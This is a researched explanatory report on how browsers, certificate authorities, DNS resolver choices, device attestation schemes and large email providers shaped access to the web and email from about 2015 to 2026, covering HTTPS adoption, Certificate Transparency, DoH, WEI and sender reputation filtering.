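This convenience also gives the CDN more control. To answer visitors on a site's behalf, the CDN needs a private key that works for that site. It can then read traffic that HTTPS hides from everyone else along the route. Earlier research cited by Mirian and colleagues found that popular sites routinely shared their private keys.

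### Asking without a penalty

*Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether persuasion would be enough without penalties. It studied sites that already used HTTPS but had one of four faults. They ran an outdated version of the encryption protocol, used weak settings, failed to send the intermediate certificates that browsers need to complete the chain of trust, or had a certificate that was about to expire.

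In the main round in March 2018, the researchers sent about 14,000 messages through Search Console, a free Google service that tells website owners about problems with their sites. They sent another 7,000 from a University of California, Berkeley, address to the contacts listed in public records of domain registrations. About 8,000 control sites received nothing. Each message explained the fault, why it mattered and how to fix it. The researchers varied the wording, subject line and language, then checked the sites every day for 56 days.

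Where the messages had a measurable effect, they made a site 25% to 56% more likely to fix its fault in any given period. But few sites would have fixed these faults anyway, so the gain over the control group was less than 10 percentage points. Between 7% and 34% of notified sites made the fix, depending on the fault. The messages' wording and language made no detectable difference. Recipients opened about 61% of the Search Console messages, so many owners read the message and did nothing, some for reasons such as keeping their sites working on old devices.

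By contrast, about 85–90% of the control sites with expiring certificates replaced them within two weeks without receiving any message. Many renewals were automatic, and if an owner forgot, visitors would have seen a full-page warning.

Zeng and colleagues also tested their messages on site owners who faced a deadline. Google and Mozilla had announced that their browsers would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then a major CA, and would begin showing warnings in April 2018. The researchers found 715 sites with affected certificates, notified 665 of them and left 50 as a control group. After 40 days, about 90% of the sites had replaced their certificates, with no detectable difference between the groups. With only 50 control sites, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but most owners did not need the message.

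The contrast between at most 34% and about 90% is the best evidence here that a browser's threat works, but the comparison was not randomized, because the researchers randomly assigned messages but not penalties. Sites with Symantec certificates also received publicity from several organizations, and replacing a certificate may be easier than changing settings that old devices depend on. All of the sites had already adopted HTTPS, so the experiment is weaker evidence about owners who had never tried it.

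### How far the data can separate pressure from cost

Neither Let's Encrypt, which opened in December 2015, nor the password warnings of 2017 can have started the growth of HTTPS, because it was already under way. On a network link in Japan that Felt and colleagues examined, HTTPS grew from around 20% of web traffic in January 2014 to around 40% three years later. Chrome's own figures were also rising before Let's Encrypt opened. Gmail had made HTTPS its default in 2010, and Felt and colleagues say that many other large sites switched after the public learned of widespread surveillance and tampering. A $178 certificate was a trivial expense for companies of this size.

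It is harder to tell from timing what caused the later growth among small sites, because certificates were free while browser warnings were spreading. Google also announced the password warnings months in advance, so a site that switched to encryption before they began in 2017 may have been responding to the announcement.

In August 2017, the same browsers were penalizing all of these sites, yet adoption ranged from 24% at GoDaddy to 81% at Cloudflare, so a difference in browser pressure can't explain the gap. Cost seems to have mattered most to small sites. Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates of 17% of the less popular sites, compared with 4% of the popular ones. Among sites that changed certificate authorities, 29% of the less popular ones moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 8% of the popular ones.

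But cost does not fully explain the spread of encryption. Between August and December 2017, 11% of popular sites obtained a valid certificate for the first time, compared with 4.9% of other sites, even though free certificates saved popular sites relatively little. Warnings, new features and customers' expectations could all have contributed.

The evidence that cost affected the adoption of encryption is stronger than the evidence that browser penalties did, partly because cost varied between sites and researchers could compare them. Browser penalties reached every public website at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The lack of a measured effect therefore doesn't mean the penalties had little effect.

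There may also be no correct way to divide the credit between the browsers' penalty and the lower cost of adopting HTTPS. Suppose HTTPS is worth 0.5 to a site, the penalty for not having it is 1, and the cost of adopting it falls from 2 to 1. The owner would not adopt HTTPS because of the penalty alone, since 1.5 is less than 2, or because of the lower cost alone, since 0.5 is less than 1. With both changes, the owner would adopt it, since 1.5 is more than 1. An adoption curve can't show how many sites needed both.

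The causes were also connected. Mozilla's staff helped build Let's Encrypt while Mozilla was making its browser stricter. Let's Encrypt had automated the work, so hosts could switch on encryption for all their customers more cheaply, and they may have done so because those customers feared browser warnings. Most plausibly, large sites led the early growth for their own reasons, while free certificates and defaults let small sites follow. Browser pressure probably sped up adoption in both groups, but by an unknown amount. The strictest penalties came after compliance had become cheap, so this history is not evidence that they would have worked at 2015 prices.

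### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, a retrofit to the certificate system, shows the browser makers' power more clearly than the spread of HTTPS does, because no comparable fall in price came with it. It addressed a weakness that wider use of HTTPS could not fix. Any trusted CA could issue a certificate for any website, and CAs rarely published complete lists of what they had issued, so a site's owner might never learn of a false one. In 2011, attackers compromised a CA called DigiNotar, and it issued false certificates. Manousis and colleagues report that these were later used to intercept web users' connections. *Mission Accomplished* (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, 2017) names such compromises as a reason for Certificate Transparency and several other security features of the period.

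Google engineers began designing the system that year, and the IETF published it in June 2013. Before issuing a certificate, a CA creates a preliminary version with a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA sends this version to several public logs. Each log checks that the certificate leads back to a recognized root and returns a signed, dated promise to publish it, normally within 24 hours. The CA adds these promises to the final certificate. When a browser connects to the site, it checks both the certificate and the promises, and refuses the connection if there are too few promises. Chrome and Safari now require two for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one.

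An operator can only add entries to a log. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. The operator signs this final fingerprint. Altering or deleting an old entry would change it, so anyone who had kept an earlier one could detect the tampering.

A CA can still issue a false certificate, but browsers will reject it unless it is publicly logged. Someone still has to check the logs, so many companies use monitoring services that alert them when a certificate for their domain appears in one.

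Some CAs took part voluntarily. DigiCert began in September 2013, and Let's Encrypt committed to logging its certificates from the start. But many traditional CAs had little to gain from exposing their own mistakes and did not make their records public. As a result, in 2016 Manousis and colleagues could not use the logs to reconstruct websites' earlier use of HTTPS.

Google made logging compulsory in stages. In 2015, Chrome began requiring it for new "extended validation" certificates, for which CAs charge more and check the applicant's identity more thoroughly. In June 2016, Google extended the rule to all new certificates from Symantec, which had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. In April 2018, Google extended the rule to every CA.

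The stages also solved the problem of unsigned messages. Chrome could tell from a certificate's type, issuer and date whether it should contain proof of logging, so it could reject certificates that lacked the proof without rejecting older, legitimate ones. Only the CAs had to change their systems, while millions of website owners had to do nothing. Firefox did not require logging on desktop until February 2025. By then CAs had been meeting Chrome's rule for almost seven years, so Mozilla presumably risked blocking very few sites.

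The system also gave Google a say in who could run a log. In April 2016, Google stopped accepting the Certly log because it had been online less than 99% of the time. Until February 2022, Google's rules also required certificates to carry a promise from one of Google's own logs. So for nearly four years, public websites depended on Google to log any new certificate they used to reach Chrome users.

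## Disputes over encrypted DNS and device attestation, 2018 to 2023

Even when web pages were encrypted, browsers still looked up websites' network addresses without encryption. In 2018 Mozilla began testing encrypted lookups in Firefox, and critics objected that the change would give users' browsing histories to one company, Cloudflare. Mozilla went ahead with the change. In 2023 critics raised a similar objection to a Google proposal that would let websites request proof of what a visitor's device was running. Google withdrew the proposal, although Apple had already released a similar feature.

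### What a lookup reveals

A resolver is a server that looks up addresses in the domain name system (DNS) for users. The user's internet provider usually runs it, though anyone can choose a public one, such as Google's. *Enhanced Performance and Privacy via Resolver-Less DNS* (2019) cites a measurement in which the median user made about 1,384 lookups a day for 372 different hostnames. Anyone who can read these lookups, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, might learn that a customer visited a cancer charity's website, even if HTTPS hides which pages the customer read. DNSSEC doesn't prevent this, because it signs the answers without encrypting them.

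DNS over HTTPS (DoH), which the IETF published in 2018, sends each lookup to the resolver inside an encrypted web request, so the local network can no longer read it. The resolver must still read the lookup to answer it, so the user's privacy depends on who runs the resolver. Silicon UK's *Mozilla Turns On DoH By Default For US Firefox Users* pointed out that internet providers can also still collect data in other ways.

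DNS over HTTPS (DoH) hardly had a bootstrapping problem, because one browser maker and one resolver could protect all of the browser's users without websites having to do anything. This also made the browser maker's choice of resolver very important.

### Cloudflare as Firefox's default

Mozilla made Cloudflare the default DNS resolver in a 2018 test version of Firefox. The security company Sophos reported that critics objected because Cloudflare already handled traffic for many websites and because relying on one resolver created a single point of failure. They also thought users should have to opt in, and disliked that Firefox silently overrode users' existing settings.

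*Firefox continues push to bring DNS over HTTPS by default* announced that Mozilla would begin making DoH the default for American users in February 2020. Existing users would see a notice and could switch back. An opinion article published by the Asia-Pacific internet address registry (APNIC, 2019) had objected that nobody would ask users first, and that people were confusing encryption with privacy. Someone who trusted a local provider more than an American company could end up with less privacy.

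American internet providers lobbied Congress to slow down DoH, which would limit their ability to gather data on customers' browsing, as Morris (2019) reported in *Google and Mozilla Fight With Internet Providers Over a New Protocol*. Much of their case concerned the possibility that Google would send Chrome users' lookups to itself. According to *ISPs lied to Congress to spread confusion about encrypted DNS, Mozilla says* (2019), however, Google had announced that Chrome would keep each user's existing DNS provider and use DoH only if that provider offered it. Mozilla was planning to move users to another company, but Firefox had fewer users and the providers seemed less worried about it.

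The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2019) and two consumer groups told Congress that the providers had misrepresented the browser makers' plans. Elsewhere, EFF conceded that centralized DNS might harm privacy in the long run, but argued that this would not be a problem if everyone adopted DoH.

Mozilla replied in *Trusted Recursive Resolvers* that encryption solved only half the problem, and that companies that can see people's lookups also had to change how they handle the data. Mozilla had first published conditions for resolvers in *DNS-over-HTTPS Policy Requirements for Resolvers* (2019). Under its current policy, a resolver may keep user data for at most 24 hours, and only to run the service. It may not sell the data or combine it with other data to identify people. It should not block websites by default unless the law requires it, and then it must normally publish a list of the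 blocked sites. It must also report each year on requests from law enforcement. Mozilla said that no money changed hands for the traffic, according to a ZDNet report quoted on Slashdot.

These terms may well have protected many Americans better than their providers' terms did, but they also gave Mozilla new power to decide at its sole discretion which resolvers to admit or remove, and to change the conditions with 30 days' notice. The arrangement resembles a root program on a smaller scale. In an article for RIPE Labs, Campling welcomed the changes that followed a public consultation but argued that Mozilla had more work to do before expanding the program.

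Networks can also stop Firefox from turning on DoH by default. Before doing so, Firefox looks up the domain use-application-dns.net through the network's own resolver. If the network blocks that domain, Firefox leaves DoH off unless the user has turned it on. Finch (2020), in *Firefox and DNS-over-HTTPS*, wrote that the University of Cambridge had blocked the domain since the previous September as a precaution, although Mozilla did not plan to make DoH the default in the UK. Schools can block the domain to keep their web filters working, but network operators who want to snoop on users can do so just as easily.

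It is hard to say whether lookups became as concentrated as the critics feared. *Measuring the Availability and Response Times of Public Encrypted DNS Resolvers* (2022) cites a finding that the top 10% of resolvers handle about half of all DNS traffic, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of Firefox's default or compare concentration before and after it. Dividing lookups among several resolvers is at least technically possible. In *K-resolver* (2020), Hoang, Lin and colleagues built a version of Firefox that did this, so that no resolver could see a user's whole browsing history. Pages loaded somewhat more slowly, mainly because of where the resolvers were.

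### How a phone can vouch for its user

Attestation is a statement by a device or platform maker that a client, the program making a request, uses approved hardware or software. Many phones and computers contain a protected component that holds its own signing key and that the owner can't modify. EFF's *WEI?* explains that this component can check each stage of startup and then sign a description of the device's software. Some privacy tools make a browser misreport what it is, but they can't forge a signed description.

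Apple brought a form of attestation to the web in 2022 with Private Access Tokens. They were meant to spare people CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues had drafted the protocol in *Private Access Tokens* (2021) while working for Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Fastly, another CDN company.

To check a visitor, a website sends the browser a challenge, and the visitor's iPhone asks Apple to vouch for it. According to the newsletter Educated Guesswork, Apple checks that the hardware is genuine and that the user's iCloud account is in good standing, and can limit how many tokens a device gets. If the device passes, a separate company, the issuer, signs a token without seeing its final form. The iPhone sends the token to the website, which checks the issuer's signature. Apple told developers that the website can't use the token to identify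 or recognize the visitor. This privacy depends on Apple and the issuer staying independent, and Mozilla (2026) points out that they could track users if they colluded.

Cloudflare and Fastly were the first issuers. Cloudflare promised in *Private Access Tokens* to request and use the tokens automatically, so its customers did not have to do anything. Visitors with other devices could still solve a CAPTCHA.

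### Web Environment Integrity

In April 2023 four Google engineers proposed a broader system, Web Environment Integrity (WEI). *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way to help websites detect fake engagement on social media, cheating in games and advertisements shown only to bots. Websites already tried to do this by fingerprinting, or recognizing a browser by its combination of features. Fingerprinting also lets websites track people, and the engineers hoped to replace it with a signed statement that contained less detail.

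Under WEI, a web page would ask for an attestation tied to the request it was about to make, so that a thief could not reuse the attestation for a different request. The attester, typically the operating system's maker, would sign a token containing its name and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. The page would pass the token to the website's server, which would check the signature and decide what to do. Wiser and colleagues ruled out including a unique device number but had not decided whether to include the browser's name.

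The engineers had considered Apple's approach, but its tokens reveal so little that websites can't tell the attester when it has approved a bot or rejected a person. The engineers thought attesters needed this feedback to keep up with attackers.

Wiser and colleagues acknowledged the main danger, which was that a website might block operating systems that could not supply an attestation or, if the token named the browser, browsers its operator disliked. They tentatively proposed a "holdback", in which a device would act as though it could not attest for a small percentage of device-website pairs. A website that rejected everyone without a token would then also reject some of its ordinary visitors.

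Whether a holdback keeps a site from requiring attestation depends on the holdback's size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a site's visitors can't attest, and the site would accept losing up to 8% of its visitors to get rid of bots. Without a holdback, it would require attestation. A 2% holdback would raise the loss to 5% + 0.02 × 95%, or 6.9%, and the site would still require attestation. A 5% holdback would raise the loss to 9.75%, and the site would have to let unattested visitors in.

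EFF doubted that Google would choose a large enough holdback percentage, because a small one would benefit Google's advertising business. It also expected some sites to tell rejected users to reset their browser data until they got a token. By contrast, companies that fight fraud thought a holdback would make attestation less useful, according to Wiser (2023) in the discussion that followed his announcement, *Intent to Prototype*. He also noted that bots could hide among the users the holdback affected.

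### Objections and withdrawal

Mozilla opposed the proposal, arguing that any browser that implements common standards is automatically part of the web and that no single party decides which devices may access it. EFF accepted that attestation might reduce some fraud but thought the benefits would go mainly to website owners and users would lose control over their own computers.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who worked on browsers. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged Google to retract the proposal. He expected publishers to start rejecting browsers that support extensions, which include ad blockers. He also thought the security benefit was marginal at best, because an approved device can have a malicious user. Rick Byers, a developer on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, pointed out that someone could attach an AI-controlled screen,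 keyboard and mouse to a fully approved device. Byers also asked what would happen to people who built their own browsers. Wiser said that a holdback might be the answer.

Microsoft's Alex Russell, one of the people responsible for approving Chromium features, wrote that the proposal did not explain the needs or the risks well enough to be approved. On November 2, 2023, Wiser announced that Google had dropped the proposal and would remove its code from Chromium. Google planned a narrower trial with selected media companies for WebViews, the web pages that appear inside Android apps (Google, 2023). Wiser said this feature would not reach web browsers.

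### Why the outcomes differed

| | Encrypted DNS in Firefox | Private Access Tokens | Web Environment Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | A resolver Mozilla approved | Apple, with a separate issuer | Usually the operating system's maker |
| How a user could switch | Change a setting | Buy a different device, if its maker offered tokens | Change operating system or device |
| Who could refuse | Users and networks | Websites, by ignoring tokens | Websites, by ignoring attestations |
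| Likely result of going without | Unencrypted lookups | A CAPTCHA | Possible exclusion from websites |
| Outcome | US default from 2020 | In use from 2022 | Withdrawn in 2023 |

Wiser gave no reason for the withdrawal beyond the feedback Google had received, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork. The most plausible one is that users could do without DoH more easily than they could have done without WEI. A Firefox user who turned off DoH could still open every website, and one who distrusted Cloudflare could choose another resolver in the settings. A person whose device failed WEI's test might have had to replace the device.

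That doesn't explain why Apple met so little resistance. Lauren Liberda, another participant in the Chromium discussion, argued that websites could not require Apple's tokens without losing most of their visitors, whereas Chrome's reach would have made such a requirement practical. Russell replied that Apple has more influence than its number of customers suggests, because they are wealthy and account for much of many businesses' revenue. Daniel Shumway thought that attestation-based tokens would also be dangerous if other browsers adopted them, and that Google drew more scrutiny because it developed Chromium in the open and people trusted it less. HTTP Toolkit noted that Apple had already deployed an "extremely similar system".

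Both explanations are probably partly true. Apple controlled the browser, the operating system and the device, so it could release its tokens without persuading other browser makers. Google presented its idea in a public forum that included reviewers from other companies, and opponents had six months to fight it.

### Where both stand in 2026

In January 2026, Mozilla's list of resolvers still had Cloudflare as Firefox's default in the United States, Russia and Ukraine, and CIRA as the default in Canada. Users worldwide could select NextDNS, which Mozilla had admitted in 2019 as its second provider. Firefox used Comcast's resolver by default on Comcast's own network. Comcast had lobbied against encrypted DNS in 2019, and it had to accept Mozilla's contractual limits on data use to become the default there.

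Attestation has returned through Google's CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA. Holwerda (2026), in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, reported that an Android phone must have a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's own software layer, to pass reCAPTCHA's mobile check. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, says this is a serious problem for people who use GrapheneOS or other versions of Android without Google's software. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, describes an experimental form, reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, that would let companies block such phones. EFF explains that it uses the phone's camera and protected hardware to produce an attestation. As under WEI, each website would decide whether to demand one. But Google can add the check to its own service without changing a web standard, so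 other browser makers have much less opportunity to stop it.

Many apps already require attestation for access. Google's Play Integrity service replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). In November 2026 the GrapheneOS team accused Google of using flawed security checks to keep rival systems out of services such as Google Wallet. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reported that North America, home to about 35% of GrapheneOS users, had the fewest other ways to pay by phone. GrapheneOS competes with Google's Android, but its complaint is about a real weakness of attestation. A phone with secure software can still fail because nobody has approved that software.

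Governments may extend the practice. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that the European Union's age-verification project requires attestation tied to a device's hardware. Critics fear this will make the project dependent on a few approved devices and operating systems. *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that even Mozilla was adding support for Play Integrity to Firefox for Android in June 2026. Support in the app does not by itself let websites see the result of the check.

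Mozilla has also been working with Cloudflare, the Chrome team and others on an alternative called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). It relies on things an attacker can't cheaply acquire in bulk, such as paid subscriptions or established accounts. A company such as a VPN provider would give tokens to the browser of a customer with such a subscription or account. Another website could accept a token and issue a credential with a hidden balance in return. The website would learn only that the token came from some company on its trusted list. The balance would rise with good behavior and fall with abuse. An AI agent could carry its user's credential, or its operator could vouch for it.

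PACT could still produce gatekeepers. Because website operators can't see which company vouched for a newcomer, they have to treat every newcomer as if it came from the least reliable company on their list. They would also struggle to notice if one company began vouching for bots. Mozilla worries that cautious operators would then trust only a few companies, and proposes encrypted statistics that would reveal each company's overall record without identifying its users. As of June 2026, Mozilla and its partners had not published draft specifications.

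## Large mail providers and small senders, 2022 to 2026

Large mail providers have long had to decide which unfamiliar senders to trust. Google and Yahoo have enforced published authentication rules since 2024, and Microsoft since 2025. Almost anyone can meet these rules, but the providers may still refuse mail from a small server that meets them all, because they also judge senders by reputation, based mostly on evidence that only they can see.

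### Rules that anyone can meet

The rules are based on three standards. SPF is a published list of the machines allowed to send a domain's mail. DKIM adds a signature to each message, which the receiver checks against a public key in the domain's records. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

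Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required anyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM, encrypt the connection, publish matching DNS records for the server's name and address, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to those accounts must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail. The email software company GMass describes Yahoo's rules as similar, but without a numerical threshold for bulk sending. Since May 5, 2025, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* have required domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com to pass all three checks. According to APNIC's *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024), free software exists for every part of this, and publishing the records is not especially hard.

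The rules changed senders' behavior, but only as far as the rules required. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, reports a jump in DMARC records after Google and Yahoo introduced their requirements. By July 2026, 458,467 popular domains had one. However, Google accepts records with a policy of taking no action, and fewer than half of these domains asked receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that fails the DMARC check. Berezin writes that the minimal records protect nobody, which slightly overstates the problem, since Google can refuse bulk mail that fails the check regardless of the record's policy.

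### How a server gets a reputation

A receiving server has the network address of the sending machine before it accepts the text of a message. It can look up this address in a blocklist, a list of machines that an outside organization suspects of sending spam. The lookup uses the domain name system: the server reverses the order of the numbers in the address, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result as it would a website's name. If the lookup returns an address, the sender is on the list, and the server can refuse the message.

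Blocklist operators catch spammers partly with spamtraps, which are email addresses they create and never give to anyone, so whoever writes to one has probably guessed addresses or gathered them in bulk. *HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 190 million bounce messages that a Chinese mail company received over 15 months. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail, 53 used a blocklist, and all 53 used Spamhaus. The true number may be higher, because some bounce messages don't name the list. When the researchers' own test server was on Spamhaus's list, seven of 15 popular mail services rejected more than 99% of its messages.

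A mail server can end up on a blocklist even if its owner isn't a spammer. Li and colleagues found that up to 77% of the outgoing mail servers of leading websites had been on one at some point. A large company can often send through another server until the listing ends, but a person with only one server can't.

The large providers also keep their own records on senders. Google tracks sending volume and recipients' reactions for each domain and network address. It advises senders to start with a few messages to people who want them and build up slowly, because suddenly doubling the volume can lead to limits or a worse reputation. Senders who share a network address also share its reputation, and once the address reaches its quota, none of them can send. Microsoft may refuse connections from dynamic addresses, which internet providers reassign among customers and many homes use.

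Some blocklists, such as UCEPROTECT, list blocks of addresses and entire networks as well as single addresses. Russ Watson, commenting on APNIC's article, described a New Zealand business whose address was clean but belonged to a listed range of 8,192 addresses. The internet provider blamed the business, which lost money and customers' trust. In Li and colleagues' data, only about 1% of the domains that used blocklists used UCEPROTECT, so that listing may not explain every refusal of the business's mail. But most of those domains may matter little to a business in New Zealand.

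A limit on complaints can also be harder for small senders to meet. A sender of 5,000 messages a day reaches Google's 0.3% limit at 15 complaints. If a club sends its newsletter to 300 Gmail users, one spam complaint puts it over the limit for that day. The club may not find out, because Google's dashboard can show little data for low-volume senders, according to Suped's *How does Google Postmaster compliance work*.

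### Giving up after 23 years

In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, Carlos Fenollosa (2022) explains why he stopped running his own mail server, which he first set up at home in 1999. Most other servers began refusing mail from home connections, so he moved to a rented server. He used one network address for ten years, only for personal mail, and says it never sent spam. He set up SPF, DKIM, DMARC, encryption and matching directory records, enrolled in Google's and Microsoft's programs for senders, and got full marks from a public testing service. His mail still went to spam folders or, he believed, disappeared without notice. In September 2022 he moved his domain's mail to a large provider.

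Fenollosa called the large providers an oligopoly and accused them of using spam as an excuse to weaken competitors. In a footnote he half withdrew the accusation about their motives but maintained that email had become anticompetitive. His trouble began before the 2024 rules, so they can't have caused it. He already met the main technical requirements Google later imposed, but this didn't help him.

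An engineer who spent ten years at an email marketing company reaches a similar conclusion in *The Death of Decentralized Email*, but blames many small engineering decisions rather than a plot. The company's engineers could solve only part of the delivery problem, so it eventually hired full-time staff, which someone running a personal mail server doesn't have, to maintain contacts at internet providers and blocklists.

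Other people partly blame the operators. APNIC reports that some participants in an online discussion took delivery failures as a sign that the operator lacked the skills to run a modern mail server. Vadosware's *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest* (2022), a reply to Fenollosa, argues that new software has made running a server easier than ever, but accepts that delivery is unreliable. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for family members, commented on Berezin's article that Gmail usually marked the family's mail as spam and Hotmail reported that the server was on a blocklist. Kamath kept the servers going anyway.

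It is hard to tell from these accounts how common the trouble is. Operators whose mail arrives have little reason to write about it, and others may not know that their mail lands in spam folders. Surveys are not much more reliable. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* cites a 2024 survey in which 48% of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam folders, but Mailgun, which ran it, sells email delivery services.

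Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues measured small providers in *Not that Simple* (2022) by asking volunteers to email eleven test addresses, several of which could receive mail only from servers with particular features. This showed what the senders' servers could do, but not whether Gmail or Outlook would accept their mail. To find that out, researchers would have to send similar messages from many correctly configured small servers and count how many reached the inbox.

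### The case for filtering by reputation

Spam has made up more than half of all email for most of the past 20 years and peaked at 89% in 2010, according to *The Death of Decentralized Email*, though consistent figures are hard to get. Authentication alone can't stop spam, because a valid signature only identifies the domain that sent a message, and spammers can publish SPF records and sign their messages too.

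*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) offers some evidence from residential proxies, services that relay their customers' traffic through home internet connections. The researchers ran machines in these networks and recorded why spam deliveries failed. Content filters accounted for 69.49% of the failures, blocklists for 30.19% and authentication checks for only 0.31%. The order of the checks affects these shares, since a server that refuses a blocklisted address may never examine the message. The data also predate the stricter enforcement of 2025. Still, a provider that relied on authentication alone would probably have let most of this spam through.

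Residential proxies also help explain why providers distrust home connections. Spammers can use them to spread mail over many homes, so blocking one address does little to stop them. This is a weakness in Fenollosa's proposal for fairer blocklists, which would ban an address for ten minutes after its first offense, then for a day, a week and a month. The honest owner of one server could soon send again, but a spammer with thousands of addresses could switch to the next one.

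Some filters don't depend on reputation. With greylisting, a receiving server temporarily rejects a message, and the sender has to try again later. Proper mail servers retry, but many spam programs don't. Holzbauer and colleagues found that greylisting cut spam by about half without affecting regular delivery. A small server can pass this test as easily as a large one, but about half the spam still gets through, and spammers could start retrying.

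Adam Back's Hashcash, proposed in 1997, would have made the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for every recipient. One message would take almost no computing, but a million would take a lot. Hashcash doesn't identify the sender, but it had the same bootstrapping problem as authentication, since receivers who required solved puzzles before senders had adopted it would lose honest mail. Reputation filtering avoided this, because each provider could start using it without requiring senders to change anything.

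### How concentrated mailboxes are

A provider's refusal to accept mail does more harm to a sender when many of the sender's correspondents use that provider. IBM reports that Gmail serves three-quarters of American email users. Researchers usually can't count mailboxes, so they count domains, using the public records that list which server accepts each domain's mail.

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate et al., 2021) tracked domains that stayed popular between 2017 and 2021. The share with their own mail servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, while Google and Microsoft gained customers. Berezin found a steeper fall, from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) covered a much larger set of domains, including many owned by small businesses, and found less concentration.

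| Source | Domains counted | Date | Own mail server | Google and Microsoft combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 93,538 consistently popular | June 2021 | 7.9% | 39.3% |
| Berezin | About 659,000 popular | July 2026 | 22.4% | 38.6% |
| Rob | 30.3 million of all kinds | May 2026 | No separate figure | 21.6% |

The first two rows differ so much on self-hosting partly because Berezin relies on the mail server's name. The domain gsipartners.com, an example from Liu and colleagues, directed its mail to mailhost.gsipartners.com, which looks like the company's own machine but belonged to Google. Liu and colleagues caught such cases by also checking the server's certificate and greeting. Rob's lower figure is a share of domains, which can greatly understate the share of people because a bakery's domain with one mailbox counts as much as gmail.com.

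Microsoft also relays a lot of mail between other servers. *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, found Microsoft on about 70% of the routes taken by 105 million messages from 2024 that had passed through intermediate servers. The messages all came from one Chinese mail company's records, so the figure may not hold worldwide.

None of these counts shows that refusals drove people to give up their own servers. Many organizations may have switched to save work or get better spam filtering. The records also show only where a domain receives mail, while Fenollosa had trouble sending it.

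### Published rules and private judgments

Anyone can check whether a domain has an SPF record or whether a signature is valid, and everyone will get the same answer. A sender who fails can fix the fault and try again. But a sender's reputation depends on complaints, sending histories and thresholds that only the provider has, so nobody else can repeat the judgment or prove it wrong. Some secrecy is probably necessary, because spammers who knew the exact thresholds could stay just below them.

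Google's limit on complaints falls between the two, because Google publishes the limit but only Google can count the complaints. A public blocklist is also mixed, since anyone can look up an entry but may not be able to find out what led to it. Websites will have to make both kinds of decision about AI agents, because a site can still refuse an agent whose signature is valid.

A complaint posted under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* in 2025 illustrates the advantage of a published rule. Microsoft was refusing a sender's mail for inadequate authentication, although the sender reported passing all three checks. Another user suggested that the domain in the "From" line might not match the one that had passed. Whether or not this was the cause, the sender had an error message with a specific requirement that a stranger could help with, which Fenollosa did not have.

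### Notice and appeal

When Google rejects a message for breaking a published rule, it returns a code and a reason. For example, Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists code 5.7.27 for messages that fail SPF. Google began rejecting more noncompliant mail in November 2025. Rejection is a harsher penalty than the spam folder, but it gives the sender more information, because a server that files a message as spam normally reports it as delivered.

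Google offers mitigation, its term for help with delivery problems, only to bulk senders that meet every requirement. A sender whose complaint rate has exceeded 0.3% must first keep it below that level for seven consecutive days. As Google words the offer, a server that sends 20 messages a day doesn't qualify, even if it meets every requirement. IBM describes OutVoice, a four-person company whose emails were landing in spam folders, some with phishing alerts. Its representative compared using a Google form to "screaming into the void" but knew of no other recourse.

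Microsoft invites senders who follow its guidelines to contact its support team. Berezin told Kamath that Hotmail's blocklist message almost always refers to Microsoft's internal list, and that Microsoft may ignore a removal request or send a canned reply, but that requests sometimes work. In an undated notice on its support site, Microsoft acknowledges a fault that may cause it to reject mail from certain addresses more often, and asks affected senders to keep submitting tickets.

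Independent blocklists can have a clearer removal process. Li and colleagues' test servers came off the lists automatically after seven to 30 days, and many blocklist operators accept requests for earlier removal. Fenollosa wanted the large providers to also let operators of legitimate servers appeal, and to send a daily notice of the mail they had deleted. He was willing to do paperwork or pay a fee. He conceded that appeals would need staff, but thought providers could automate the rest.

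For now, the simplest remedy is to send mail through a commercial intermediary that the large providers already trust, as APNIC and Vadosware suggest. Mail sent this way can still be filtered, because Google refuses requests from email providers to exempt their mail from its filters. The small sender also takes on the intermediary's reputation, which can suffer if another customer sends spam.

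## When centralization helps and when it harms: the analysis of 2023

When a small sender gives up and routes its mail through a large company, email becomes a little more centralized. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), published by Nottingham in December 2023, examines this trend across the internet, including when it does harm and what standards writers can do about it. The document appeared in the same series as the IETF's standards, and many IETF participants discussed its drafts, but it presents Nottingham's own view, not an IETF consensus.

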